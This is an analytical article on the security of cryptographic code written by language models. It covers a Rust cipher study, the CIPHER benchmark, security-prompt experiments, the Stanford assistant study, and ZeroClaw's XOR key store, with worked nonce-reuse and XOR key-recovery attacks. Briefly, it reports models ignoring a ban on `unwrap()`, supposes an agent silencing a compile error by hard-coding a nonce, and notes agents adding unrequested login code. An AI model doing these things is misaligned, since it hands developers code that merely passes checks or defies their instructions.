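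The `unwrap()` results do show that models ignored an instruction, though. None of DeepSeek Coder's 20 compiled programs had this problem, but 32 of the other two models' 36 did. All 17 programs that compiled under the prompt prohibiting `unwrap()` came from those two models, so at least 13 of them must contain `unwrap()` or `expect()`. Some may have followed the prompt literally by using `expect()`, which it didn't mention, but that isn't the "proper error handling" it asked for.

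### Did the models keep the named scheme?

The programs seem to use the ciphers named in their prompts, but the evidence is indirect because none of the nine rules compares a program with the scheme in its prompt. The analyzer looks for programs that import AES without an authenticated mode, which would probably catch a switch to AES-CBC, and it found none. CodeQL's rule for weak ciphers also raised no alert. GitHub's *Use of a broken or weak cryptographic algorithm* lists that rule as part of the set that Elsayed and colleagues ran. Neither check would detect AES with a 128-bit key where the prompt asked for 256 bits, and the `aes-gcm` library offers both.

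The absence of deprecated interfaces is less informative. The analyzer checks for interfaces such as `NewAead`, which RustCrypto, the open-source project that maintains both encryption libraries, replaced in July 2022 (*Changelog*, 2023). A program that uses a removed interface can't compile, so it could hardly be among the 56 that did.

The prompts also made substitution unusually difficult because each named both a scheme and a library that provides very little besides that scheme. To use AES-CBC, a model would have had to ignore the instructions and add another library. Substitution is easier when a developer asks only for "AES-256-GCM", particularly in a language whose usual cryptography library offers dozens of ciphers.

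### The fixed key and the reused nonce

The two programs with critical faults both came from Gemini and used ChaCha20-Poly1305. One used the 32-byte phrase "an example very very secret key." as a fixed key. The same phrase is the key in the usage example of an older edition of the library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate chacha20poly1305*, and in the AES library's old example. If a developer deployed this program unchanged, it would use real ChaCha20-Poly1305 encryption, but anyone could look up the key. The program came from the shortest prompt, which doesn't mention keys.

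The reused nonce came from the prompt that first asks about the scheme's most critical security requirement. In outline, the code does this:

```rust
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let a = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message)?;
// further down
let b = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, Payload { msg: message, aad: header })?;
```

The program generates a good random nonce and then uses it twice. It looks like a demonstration of two features, since the first call encrypts without associated data and the second with it. A developer who copied only one of the calls would not reuse the nonce.

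Elsayed and colleagues warn that such reuse can break both confidentiality and integrity. This program loses little confidentiality because both calls encrypt the same message, so the ciphertexts are identical apart from their tags and their XOR is all zeros. An eavesdropper learns that the program sent the same message twice, but nothing about its contents.

The damage to integrity is greater. The two tags cover different data, because only the second includes the header, but they use the same r and s. Anyone who intercepts both messages and the header can solve for r and s, then compute a valid tag for any ciphertext under that nonce. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker who can guess that a certain byte is "1" can change it to "9". An attacker who knows the whole message can replace it with any text that isn't longer. The receiver will accept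 the forgery unless it keeps a record of the nonces it has seen.

The attacker still can't forge messages under other nonces. If the program had made the same mistake with AES-GCM, the attacker could have learned H and tampered with other messages under that key. If a developer adapts the code to send two different messages, their XOR also leaks.

The analyzer may have missed other faults. The researchers tested it on 20 cases translated from a standard Java collection of cryptographic mistakes. It caught 14 of the 18 faulty cases and raised no false alarms. It missed keys and nonces that reached the encryption call indirectly, such as through a chain of variables. The researchers checked every finding by hand, but they don't report reading the programs in which the analyzer found no faults. The analyzer would also wrongly flag the counter that Nir and Langley recommend, because it treats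 any loop that encrypts without drawing new randomness as reusing a nonce. No compiled program triggered that rule.

### Why CodeQL raised two false alarms and missed both faults

CodeQL raised two alerts on the 56 programs. Both were in a single AES-GCM program by GPT-4o, and both were wrong. That program fills a 12-byte array with zeros and then overwrites the zeros with random bytes:

```rust
let mut nonce = [0u8; 12];
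OsRng.fill_bytes(&mut nonce);
```

This is a standard way to create a random nonce in Rust. CodeQL tracked the zeros to the encryption call but didn't account for the second line, which replaces them, so it reported a hard-coded value. GitHub's documentation for the rule, *Hard-coded cryptographic value*, lists its precision as high and its severity as 9.8. A developer who trusted the alert would waste time on correct code.

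The same rule should have caught Gemini's fixed key, since its main purpose is to detect hard-coded keys. Elsayed and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. CodeQL may not have recognized a key written as text in quotation marks. GitHub's example of the fault uses an array of zeros instead, and an earlier version of the researchers' analyzer missed keys written as text.

CodeQL missed the reused nonce for a different reason. The nonce was random, so rules against hard-coded values didn't apply. To detect the reuse, a scanner needs a rule that a nonce may be used in only one encryption call per key, and it must follow the variable through the program to count the calls. The researchers found that CodeQL's rules didn't cover this, and they suggest that custom rules could.

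The paper's reported false positive rate of 100% is based on two alerts from one program, which are too few to estimate how often CodeQL is wrong. GitHub's *Rust* (2026), a code change from June and July, has since revised the rule to remove false alarms that arise when a program combines a constant with a variable. In a trial run, the change removed two false alarms but also one correct alert, a loss the developers then worked to fix.

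### How far 56 programs can go

Elsayed and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. At 0, it picks the most likely piece, so ten requests with the same prompt tend to produce nearly the same program.

The results fit this. DeepSeek Coder's 20 compiled programs all came from two combinations of scheme and prompt, so all ten programs compiled in each of those and none did in its other six. All ten of GPT-4o's AES programs under the fourth prompt also compiled, but none of its ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs did under any prompt. In at least 13 of the 24 combinations, therefore, either every program compiled or none did. The paper's significance tests treat the 240 programs as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

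If a model replaced the named scheme with probability p, the chance of seeing no replacement in n independent programs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 56, that chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 5%, so a higher rate would be unlikely. But the 56 programs came from at most 14 combinations, and if each combination counts as one observation, the limit rises to about 19%. The study rules out frequent substitution by these models for this kind of request, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from 10%.

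There is also a mistake in the paper's breakdown by model and scheme. It divides each count by 60, but four prompts with ten programs each make 40. The counts themselves add up to 56, and with the right denominator they are:

| Model | AES-256-GCM compiled | ChaCha20-Poly1305 compiled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 40 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |

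Even after the correction, each model could, for the most part, write working code for only one of the two schemes. DeepSeek Coder's clean results also cover only AES-GCM under two of the prompts, so they are weak evidence of how it compares with Gemini.

A more serious problem with the paper's explanation of the failures is that it treats a real function as nonexistent. The researchers attribute 41.3% of the failures to calls to functions that don't exist, and give `generate_nonce()` and `Nonce::generate()` as examples. But RustCrypto added `generate_nonce()` in August 2022, and the usage example in RustCrypto's *Crate aes_gcm* calls it. In their fourth prompt, the researchers told the models to use it, and Gemini's program with the reused nonce called it and compiled. `Nonce::generate()` appears in the example in a newer edition of *Crate aes_gcm*, but it was the wrong call for version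 0.10, which the prompts specified.

A missing import may account for some of these failures. RustCrypto's example imports `AeadCore`, which supplies `generate_nonce()`. If a program leaves out that import, the compiler reports that it can't find the function, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the model invented it.

The distinction matters most for the prompt that asked questions first. Only 4 of its 60 programs compiled, and 46 of the 56 failures involved functions that the researchers class as non-existent, most often for generating nonces. They conclude that reasoning about security first leads models to invent functions, and that this style of prompt is unsuitable for cryptographic code. But if many of the programs only lacked an import, they were right to generate a fresh nonce and needed just one more line to compile.

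Elsayed and colleagues judged each model on its first answer, but a current coding agent would normally run the compiler, read the error and try again. If the call to `generate_nonce()` fails to compile, the right repair is to add the missing import. An agent could also remove the error by replacing the call with a fixed nonce, such as the text "unique nonce" used in the old documentation's example. That version compiles and decrypts correctly, but it uses the same nonce for every message. An agent facing this error is in a similar position to the two students who gave up on bcrypt and ended up with SHA-256. An experiment on requests that name an algorithm would therefore need to let the model repair its code and then check the final version.

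## Prompts that demand secure cryptography: the CIPHER benchmark

Every prompt in the Rust study named a cipher. CIPHER (Cryptographic Insecurity Profiling via Hybrid Evaluation of Responses), a benchmark from February 2026, tests how much asking for secure cryptography helps. The researchers gave seven models 150 Python tasks, each in an insecure, a neutral and a secure wording, and looked for cryptographic flaws in the code. They found at least one flaw in 74.2% of the programs written from the neutral wording and 71.7% of those written from the secure wording.

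That is a small improvement, but the way CIPHER counts flaws hides part of it.

### One task in three wordings

Each task targets one type of flaw. Suppose the target is a static initialization vector (IV). AES in CBC mode mixes an IV into the first block of a message, and a program that always uses the same IV turns equal messages into equal ciphertexts. The three prompts might then read:

- Neutral: "Write a Python function that encrypts a message before saving it."
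- Insecure: the same request, plus "Use a constant IV."
- Secure: the same request, plus "Use a fresh random IV for each message."

The neutral version is an open request. The secure version is a security request that rules out one known mistake, and a model might answer it like this:

```python
KEY = b"0123456789abcdef"

def encrypt(message: bytes) -> bytes:
    iv = os.urandom(16)
    cipher = AES.new(KEY, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
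    return iv + cipher.encrypt(pad(message, 16))
```

The IV is random, as the prompt asked. But the key is in the source code, and the ciphertext has no authentication tag. CIPHER lists both as flaws, so it counts the program as flawed, just as it would if the IV were constant.

The researchers drew five samples for each prompt, which makes 2,250 programs per model and 15,750 in total. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the judge. They told it to consider only the code, ignore comments and reassuring variable names such as `secure_key`, choose from a list of 58 flaw types, and quote the lines that contain each flaw. GPT-4o graded each program several times, and the researchers used the majority result.

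To check the judge, the researchers audited 210 outputs by hand and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.772. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.772 is good but still allows for a fair number of errors. The researchers describe the 210 outputs as 9.33% of the judged programs, but 210 is 9.33% of one model's 2,250 programs and only 1.3% of all 15,750.

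### Results by model

The table gives the share of programs with at least one flaw, and the change in percentage points from the neutral to the secure wording:

| Model | Neutral | Secure | Change | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 64.0% | −4.8 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | 73.7% | +0.1 | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 88.2% | −2.0 | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 78.5% | −7.2 | 77.9% |
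| CodeLlama 7B | 71.3% | 72.8% | +1.5 | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% | 51.3% | −2.4 | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 76.1% | 73.3% | −2.8 | 81.7% |
| All seven | 74.2% | 71.7% | −2.5 | 76.9% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence of what a developer would get today. The comparison between wordings may stay relevant for longer.

GPT-5.1 Codex's rate of flawed programs was 8.4 points higher under the secure wording than under the insecure one. But its neutral and secure rates were almost identical, so asking for security didn't make its code worse. The gap comes from an unusually low rate under the insecure wording. Claude and Gemini also did slightly better when the prompt asked for a flaw than when it didn't mention security. Perhaps these models sometimes refused or answered with a warning and very little code, which would leave the judge less code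 to find flaws in.

### The targeted flaw and the others

The researchers also measured how often the targeted flaw appeared. Secure wording in the prompt often removed it through small changes to the code, but weaknesses that the prompt didn't mention remained.

The headline rate doesn't capture this kind of progress. If a model's program for the neutral prompt has a constant IV, a fixed key and no authentication tag, and its program for the secure prompt has only the last two flaws, the second program is better, but both count as flawed. The average number of flaws per program, reported separately for each prompt wording, would better measure the effect of the prompt.

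The researchers tentatively hypothesize from this pattern that models respond to the constraints stated in the prompt but don't enforce the wider security property behind them. In the example, the stated constraint is a random IV, and the wider property is that an attacker can neither read nor alter the message. In their conclusion, however, they write that the results demonstrate this behavior. The results fit the hypothesis, but they would look much the same if the models hadn't learned that CBC needs a separate tag, or treated the request as a short demonstration and left key management to the developer.

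An experiment could separate these explanations by giving models the same task with four different additions to the prompt: a ban on constant IVs, a ban on fixed keys, a requirement only that an attacker can't read or alter the message, and a full list of the conditions for secure encryption. If the hypothesis is right, each ban should remove the flaw it covers, the general requirement should help little, and the full list should remove nearly all the flaws. If the models lack the knowledge to implement the conditions, flaws will remain even with the full list.

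Two experiments use part of this design, though neither is specifically about cryptography. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) keeps a general security reminder fixed and adds guidance on particular weaknesses, which isolates the effect of the extra detail. *SecureForge* (2026) compares a plain request, a request for secure production code, and a third version that adds information about the weakness under test.

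In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) returned 89 flawed programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable, which is some evidence that they could often recognize flaws they had just produced. But every program was flawed, so a model that calls all code vulnerable would get a perfect score. Also, most of the flaws were in C programs, in calculations of how much memory to reserve.

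Blain and Noiseux also ran 50 prompts on five models with a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation) that told the models to guard against integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage. Memory-allocation flaws, many of which come from such overflows, hardly changed. This result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because the models didn't reliably satisfy even the stated constraint.

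### What the 72% includes

Some of CIPHER's flaw types are debatable. It counts it as a flaw when code fixes a single signature algorithm, because such code is hard to update, but also when code lets the two sides negotiate a weaker one. Many protocol designers fix the algorithm precisely to avoid that negotiation. CIPHER also counts passwords that stay in memory longer than necessary, which is hard to avoid in Python because a program can't reliably erase a string. Neither objection affects the total much, since the judge reported 22 cases of the inflexible signature algorithm and 38 of the password in memory, out of roughly 17,000 flaws.

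Omissions matter far more. The most common label, "no authentication", covers encryption or message handling that can't detect tampering, and it accounts for about 4,300 flaws, a quarter of the total. This is a serious weakness in code that encrypts messages to send over a network. But when the code is a short function to be called from a larger program, that program might contain the missing check. The judge was told not to assume that missing code is correct, so it had to flag both.

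Fuller programs may also collect more flaws. Qwen2.5 Coder, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had the lowest overall rate at 56.0%, and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest at 89.1%. Their counts for individual flaw types give a hint of the reason:

| Flaw type | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 627 | 615 |
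| Hard-coded key | 266 | 88 |
| Unprotected key storage | 247 | 60 |
| Weak key derivation | 229 | 37 |
| Predictable salt or nonce | 172 | 26 |

The two models left out authentication about equally often. The last four rows account for roughly 43% of the difference in their total flaws. A complete program with a password prompt and a key file can hard-code the key, store it badly or derive it from a password with too few iterations, none of which is possible in a function that receives the key as an argument. Claude may have written more complete programs, which would give it more opportunities to introduce flaws. Until someone tests this by comparing the length and features of the programs, the ranking is poor evidence that the small model is the safer choice.

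The standard errors are also too small. For GPT-5.1 the researchers give a rate of 70.0% with a standard error of 1.0 point, which is what 2,250 independent programs would produce:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,250) ≈ 0.0097

But five samples from one prompt tend to have the same flaws. If all five always had the same flaws, each model would have only 450 independent observations, and the standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large. The true standard error is probably between these two values.

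This affects both comparisons that stand out. If all observations are independent, the pooled drop from 74.2% to 71.7% is about 2.9 standard errors, which would normally count as a clear effect. If each combination of prompt and model counts as one observation, the drop is only 1.3 standard errors. GPT-5.1 Codex's 8.4-point reversal falls from 3.5 standard errors to 1.6. Comparing the wordings task by task could recover some precision, since each task appears in all three.

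### Other tests of security prompts

A much newer experiment found a larger effect. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each build 100 web applications from a plain prompt and again with a paragraph of mandatory security requirements. One requirement was "Hash passwords with a strong, salted algorithm (bcrypt or Argon2)". Others covered database queries, session cookies and secrets in source code.

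Andročec ran the same security scanners on all 400 applications. The paragraph reduced the number of findings per application by about a third (ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), and the effect was about equal for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half.

How the findings were counted probably explains part of the contrast with CIPHER. The scanners produced 6,721 findings, an average of almost 17 per application. If Andročec had reported the share of applications with at least one finding, it could easily have been close to 100% under both prompts, which would have hidden the improvement. The newer agents and the longer list of requirements may have helped too.

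In Andročec's results, a request for security changed how much software the agents built as well as how secure it was. The security paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications declared, which brought in more packages with known high-severity vulnerabilities. The agents often added login and session code to applications that had no users. One specification was for a form that greets a visitor by name, and its secure version included the same instruction to hash passwords.

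These findings cover all of web security, and nobody confirmed that they were exploitable. The one-third reduction therefore does not provide a rate for password hashing. Even a perfect result for password hashing would show only that the agents chose one of two acceptable functions.

Blain and Noiseux found a smaller effect on older models. In their test with 50 prompts, the security instructions reduced the share of flawed programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer out of 250. Cryptography and authentication improved modestly. They founded Cobalt AI, a security start-up, and graded the programs with their own tool, COBALT.

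The consultancy IOActive tested how detailed the security wording should be. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, gave nine models six levels of instruction and scored their programs with automated detectors, where a higher score means more secure code. The averages, calculated from the individual models' scores, are:

| Security wording | Two Claude models | Seven other models |
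|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| "Write secure code" | 60.4% | 53.7% |
| Brief mention of the threat | 59.1% | 55.1% |
| Detailed principles | 60.6% | 55.7% |
| Examples of secure and insecure code | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| Request to review and fix the output | 61.7% | 55.7% |

The sentence "Write secure code" lowered the score of every model except the two from Anthropic. For the other seven, more specific wording did better than that sentence, but only the code examples brought their average back to its starting level. These results fit the idea that models need specific constraints, but the Claude results don't, because the vague request produced most of their improvement.

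These differences call for caution. When Flood ran the same prompts five times at a high temperature, a model's best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average, more than most of the changes in the table. Cryptography is also only one of the topics the scores cover, which range from mobile apps to container files. The report gives its overall average score as 58.9%, 59.8% and 58.1% in different places, which makes the smaller differences harder to trust.

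Together, the experiments support asking for security in some detail, at least with current agents. A security instruction also helped the developers in the password experiments, who could decide what to ask the assistant.

### How often did the models replace a named scheme?

CIPHER can't show whether a model departed from a design specified in the prompt. According to its instructions, the judge receives only the code, and its labels describe only weaknesses in that code. A program that uses AES-CBC without a tag gets the label "no authentication" whether the prompt asked for AES-GCM or left the choice of scheme open. If the prompt asks for AES-GCM and the model uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, the model has replaced the named scheme, but the judge has no flaw to report.

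Deprecated hash functions were a small part of the problem. The judge found weak hashing with MD5 or SHA-1 only 206 times, so it affected at most 1.3% of the programs. GPT-5.1 had four cases and DeepSeek Coder had 80. Some of the 206 cases may have followed an insecure prompt that asked for the old function. The rate must be higher among tasks that involve hashing, since many of the 150 tasks don't. Weak key derivation was more common, with 713 cases, but that label covers both unsuitable functions, such as fast hashes, and suitable functions used without a salt or with too few iterations.

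An older study separates the two somewhat better. In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for 30 answers to each of 48 programming tasks in September 2023, without mentioning security. Of the 740 answers that contained valid programs for Java's built-in cryptography, only eight used the wrong interface for the task. Four of these were supposed to derive a key from a password but computed a plain hash with `MessageDigest`, and two used an ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one the task called for.

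About 62% of the programs that used the right interface misused it, with fixed keys, predictable salts, or fewer than 1,000 iterations for deriving a key. All of the programs for general symmetric encryption contained misuse, and most used ECB. Java defaults to ECB when code requests AES without specifying a mode, so a reviewer may see only "AES" in the source. Because the right interface can still run ECB or MD5, the count of eight wrong interfaces understates how often GPT-4 chose a weak primitive.

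Mousavi and colleagues graded only the code, but they noticed that some answers used MD5 while recommending SHA-256 in the accompanying text. A developer who copied only the code would have missed the recommendation.

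## Home-made ciphers: the Stanford user study and an XOR scheme in agent software

GPT-4's weak Java programs mostly misused standard algorithms. In an older Stanford University experiment, programmers with an AI assistant often submitted ciphers that protect almost nothing. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people short programming tasks and randomly assigned 33 of them an AI assistant. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI Codex model replaced years ago. All participants could search the web.

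One task asked for two Python functions, one to encrypt a string with a given key and one to decrypt it. The task named no cipher, and participants wrote their own prompts. Only 1% of all prompts in the study mentioned security. The results, converted from the paper's percentages into people, were:

| Submitted program | With assistant (33) | Without (14) |
|---|---|---|
| No security mistakes | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
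| No authentication, or faulty padding | 5 (15%) | 4 (29%) |
| Trivial cipher, unsafe mode or unsafe library | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
| Not classifiable | 4 (12%) | 2 (14%) |

Of the 17 insecure programs in the assistant group, 14 used a trivial cipher, such as a substitution cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute. Anyone can break that by counting letters. The assistant contributed to 12 of the 14. In the group without the assistant, at most two people used a trivial cipher. Authentication was missing from 22 of the 33 programs in the assistant group and from at most six of the 12 classifiable programs in the group without it.

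Twenty-two people with the assistant wrote code that correctly encrypted and decrypted messages of any length, but 12 of those programs were insecure, compared with one of the 11 correct programs written without the assistant.

A less obvious failure involved AES in EAX mode, an authenticated encryption mode. The assistant's code produced the ciphertext but didn't return the authentication tag, so the participant assumed the tag was unnecessary. This participant had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class.

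### How confident the participants were, and how far to trust the numbers

After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. On every task, the assistant group was more confident on average. Among people whose encryption programs were insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. But only two people without the assistant wrote an insecure encryption program, so the 2.0 is probably the average of two answers.

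The small comparison group also limits the main result. The difference in insecure programs between the groups is significant in a simple test (p = 0.017). Perry and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusts for security classes, student status and programming experience. In that regression, the odds of avoiding an insecure cipher were about 8.5 times higher without the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 50. The p-value of 0.018 is above the researchers' threshold of 0.01, which corrects for multiple tests. About 85% of the participants were students, and participants faced no consequences if their code was insecure.

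Another task in the study came closer to specifying a secure design, because it told participants to sign a message with a key for ECDSA, a standard signature scheme. Only one of the 33 people with the assistant did this securely, compared with three of the 14 without it (p = 0.039). The usual mistake was to use the library's poor source of randomness. ECDSA needs an unpredictable secret number for every signature, and anyone who learns one of these numbers can compute the signing key. However, this mistake was about equally common with the assistant (61%) and without it (64%). Most of the gap in secure answers arose because the assistant group wrote more programs that didn't run or that the researchers couldn't classify.

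Other studies found smaller or opposite effects. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a qualitative study, cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs. Yardim and colleagues later found that freelancers who used AI for password storage often did better than those who didn't. The Stanford result is best read as showing what an early code model did when people asked it for encryption without naming a cipher.

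### ZeroClaw's XOR cipher

An XOR cipher with a random 256-bit key looks more secure than a substitution cipher, which is easy to recognize as weak. ZeroClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer, briefly used such an XOR cipher to store API keys, the passwords software uses to log in to paid services.

The README for that version of ZeroClaw (2026) described API keys as "encrypted by default". The store appeared in the list of source files further down as "XOR + local key file", so a reader who knew what that meant could have spotted the weakness.

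The program generated a 32-byte key and saved it in a separate file that only the user could read. To encrypt a secret, it XORed the first byte with the first byte of the key, the second with the second, and so on, starting again at the beginning of the key after 32 bytes. ZeroClaw is written in Rust, but the same cipher fits in two lines of Python:

```python
def xor_cipher(data, key):
    return bytes(b ^ key[i % len(key)] for i, b in enumerate(data))
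```

The same function decrypts.

XOR encryption is unbreakable if the key is random, at least as long as the message and never reused. ZeroClaw's scheme was flawed because it used the same 32-byte key for every secret.

### Recovering the key from one known secret

One purpose of the encryption was to limit the damage if a user accidentally published the configuration file, for example in a public code repository. An attacker would then have the encrypted secrets but not the key file.

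Suppose the attacker also knows one of the secrets. The user may have once posted an API key in a forum, cancelled it, and left it in the configuration. XORing that secret with its ciphertext gives the key, because

C ⊕ P = (P ⊕ K) ⊕ P = K

Here is the attack with a key of four bytes instead of 32. All bytes are in hexadecimal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
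| Known secret, "sk-12345" | 73 | 6b | 2d | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Its ciphertext | 29 | 78 | ea | b9 | 68 | 20 | f3 | bd |
| XOR of these two rows | 5a | 13 | c7 | 88 | 5a | 13 | c7 | 88 |
| Ciphertext of another secret | 29 | 78 | ea | d9 | 22 | 24 | aa | c4 |
| XOR with the row above | 73 | 6b | 2d | 51 | 78 | 37 | 6d | 4c |
| The same bytes as text | s | k | - | Q | x | 7 | m | L |

The third row repeats after four bytes, so the attacker learns the key (5a 13 c7 88) and its length. XORing the other ciphertext with the key gives "sk-Qx7mL". With ZeroClaw's real key length, an attacker who knows one secret of 32 characters or more can decrypt every other secret in the file.

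An attacker who knows only the start of a secret can recover part of the key. The two ciphertexts in the table both start with 29 78 ea because both secrets start with "sk-", a common prefix for API keys. This prefix reveals bytes of the key, as noted in the commit message of ZeroClaw's *fix*, the change that replaced the cipher.

The leak is worse than three bytes out of 32 when the secret is longer than the XOR key, because the key repeats. Suppose a service issues 73-character secrets that all begin with the same nine characters. Those characters reveal nine bytes of the key, which also decrypt characters 33 to 41 and 65 to 73. The attacker then has 27 of the 73 characters, which isn't enough to log in. Breaking the scheme still takes more known text or more secrets encrypted under the same key.

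The cipher had no authentication tag either. If someone changed a stored value, ZeroClaw would decrypt it to a different value and usually fail to detect the change.

ChaCha20-Poly1305 also uses XOR, but its keystream changes with every nonce, so knowing one secret doesn't help an attacker decrypt the others.

### How ZeroClaw moved to ChaCha20-Poly1305

*Commit Graph* (2026), a copy of the project's history, dates the XOR version to 02:41 US Eastern time on 14 February 2026. A contributor, Víctor R. Escobar, wrote the replacement about five hours later, and the project merged it at 09:00.

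The new code generates a random 12-byte nonce for each secret and stores it with the ciphertext and tag. It marks these values with the prefix `enc2:`, while the XOR values had `enc:`, and the program uses the prefix to choose the decryption method. Old configurations kept working, but their secrets stayed under the XOR cipher until something rewrote them.

Later that day, ZeroClaw gained a function to do the rewriting. It decrypts an `enc:` value with XOR, encrypts the result with ChaCha20-Poly1305, and returns both the secret and the new `enc2:` value. The rest of the program then has to save the new value. The function also logs a warning that the old format is insecure and that a future release will remove it.

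After the migration, the new cipher still used the old key file, so users didn't have to replace it. But if an attacker had already worked out the key from leaked XOR values, they could also decrypt everything the installation later protected with ChaCha20-Poly1305. Generating a new key during the migration would have prevented that. Few users can have been at risk, since the XOR version was current for only a little over six hours, but a project that had used such a cipher for years would need to replace the key, and probably the secrets too.

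The authentication tag doesn't stop someone who can edit the configuration file from replacing an API key with their own, because ZeroClaw still accepts values with no prefix as plain text.

*Commit Graph* also records a smaller repair, made on the evening of 14 February. The original code made the key from two UUIDs, random identifiers with six fixed bits each, so 244 of the key's 256 bits were unpredictable. That was already far too many to guess, but the new code generates all 256 bits at random.

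### Did an AI write either version?

The commit that introduced the XOR cipher lists only a developer called argenis de la rosa as author. The commit that replaced the cipher with ChaCha20-Poly1305 lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as co-author with Escobar. So an AI probably helped write the stronger version, though the credit doesn't show whether Claude or Escobar noticed the problem or chose the new cipher.

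The missing credit on the XOR version proves little, because developers can turn off the credit that some coding tools add automatically, or paste in code from a chat window. The same project owner credited Claude in a commit two days later, so the owner had used an assistant by then, but this doesn't establish who wrote the cipher. The commits also don't include the instructions behind them, so if an assistant did write the XOR code, it might have been asked to. ZeroClaw therefore illustrates how a home-made cipher fails, but it isn't evidence that assistants substitute one for a named scheme.

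### Falling back to XOR when a library is missing

ZeroClaw's XOR cipher was at least easy to find, because the code had no other method. A weak cipher is harder to notice when the program uses it only under certain conditions. Suppose a developer asks for ChaCha20-Poly1305 in Python and gets this:

```python
try:
    from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import ChaCha20Poly1305
except ImportError:
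    ChaCha20Poly1305 = None

def encrypt(message, key):
    if ChaCha20Poly1305 is None:
        return xor_cipher(message, key)
    nonce = os.urandom(12)
    return nonce + ChaCha20Poly1305(key).encrypt(nonce, message, None)
```

The function uses the requested scheme on the developer's computer, which has the `cryptography` library, but on a server that is missing the library it uses XOR and reports no problem. Users won't notice, because a decryption function with the same branch will read the data back correctly. To catch the problem, the developer would have to read the branch and realize that it might run.

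It's safer to delete the `try` block and let the import fail. The program then stops before it has encrypted anything, and the error message shows which library is missing. Installing it usually takes one command. If the program continues with XOR, the weakly encrypted data piles up, and somebody later has to find it, re-encrypt it and replace any secret that may have leaked.

A fallback probably looks helpful because a service that can't start is useless. But the operator can fix an outage by installing the library, unlike a leak, which is permanent once an attacker has read the secret. Stopping with an error also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as the student SA4's failed bcrypt import showed.

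pypdf, a Python library for PDF files, handles the missing dependency more carefully. PDF files can use either AES or RC4, an older and weaker cipher. If no suitable cryptography library is present, pypdf supplies its own RC4 code, but its error message for AES says that AES requires the `cryptography` package. It doesn't use RC4 in place of AES.

### A fallback during decryption

Programs that replace an old cipher still need to read data encrypted with it, which can also create a risky fallback. The Rust library orca_core once protected secrets much like ZeroClaw, by XORing them with a repeating 32-byte key. A later version, in *store.rs*, encrypts them with AES-256-GCM. The source code doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote either version.

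ZeroClaw checks a value's prefix to decide how to decrypt it, and returns an error if an `enc2:` value fails authentication. Values in orca_core have no such prefix. The library tries AES-GCM first and, if that fails for any reason, treats the value as old XOR data. But AES-GCM also fails when somebody has tampered with the value or the key is wrong, and in those cases the program should stop.

Another bug happens to limit the damage. The fallback first converts the stored text from hexadecimal, using a function that crashes if the text has an odd number of characters. Every AES-GCM value in this format has an odd length because a colon separates the nonce from the ciphertext, so the program crashes instead of returning nonsense.

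If a developer fixed only the crash, a lost key file could destroy the stored secrets. The library creates a new key when it can't find the old one. AES-GCM decryption would fail for every secret under the new key, and the XOR fallback would turn them into nonsense. The library would then save the nonsense over the originals as migrated data, so restoring the old key from a backup would no longer help. A label like ZeroClaw's `enc2:` avoids this, as long as the program never tries the old cipher on a value with the new label.

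### ML-KEM, OPAQUE and other less common schemes

AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 have well-maintained libraries in most languages, so an assistant only has to call the right function. If a developer asks for a less common scheme and the assistant has no suitable library, it may write a simplified version. The Rust experiment doesn't show how likely this is, because it tested only those two ciphers and named a library for each. The Stanford study's ECDSA task doesn't show this either, because ECDSA is also a common scheme.

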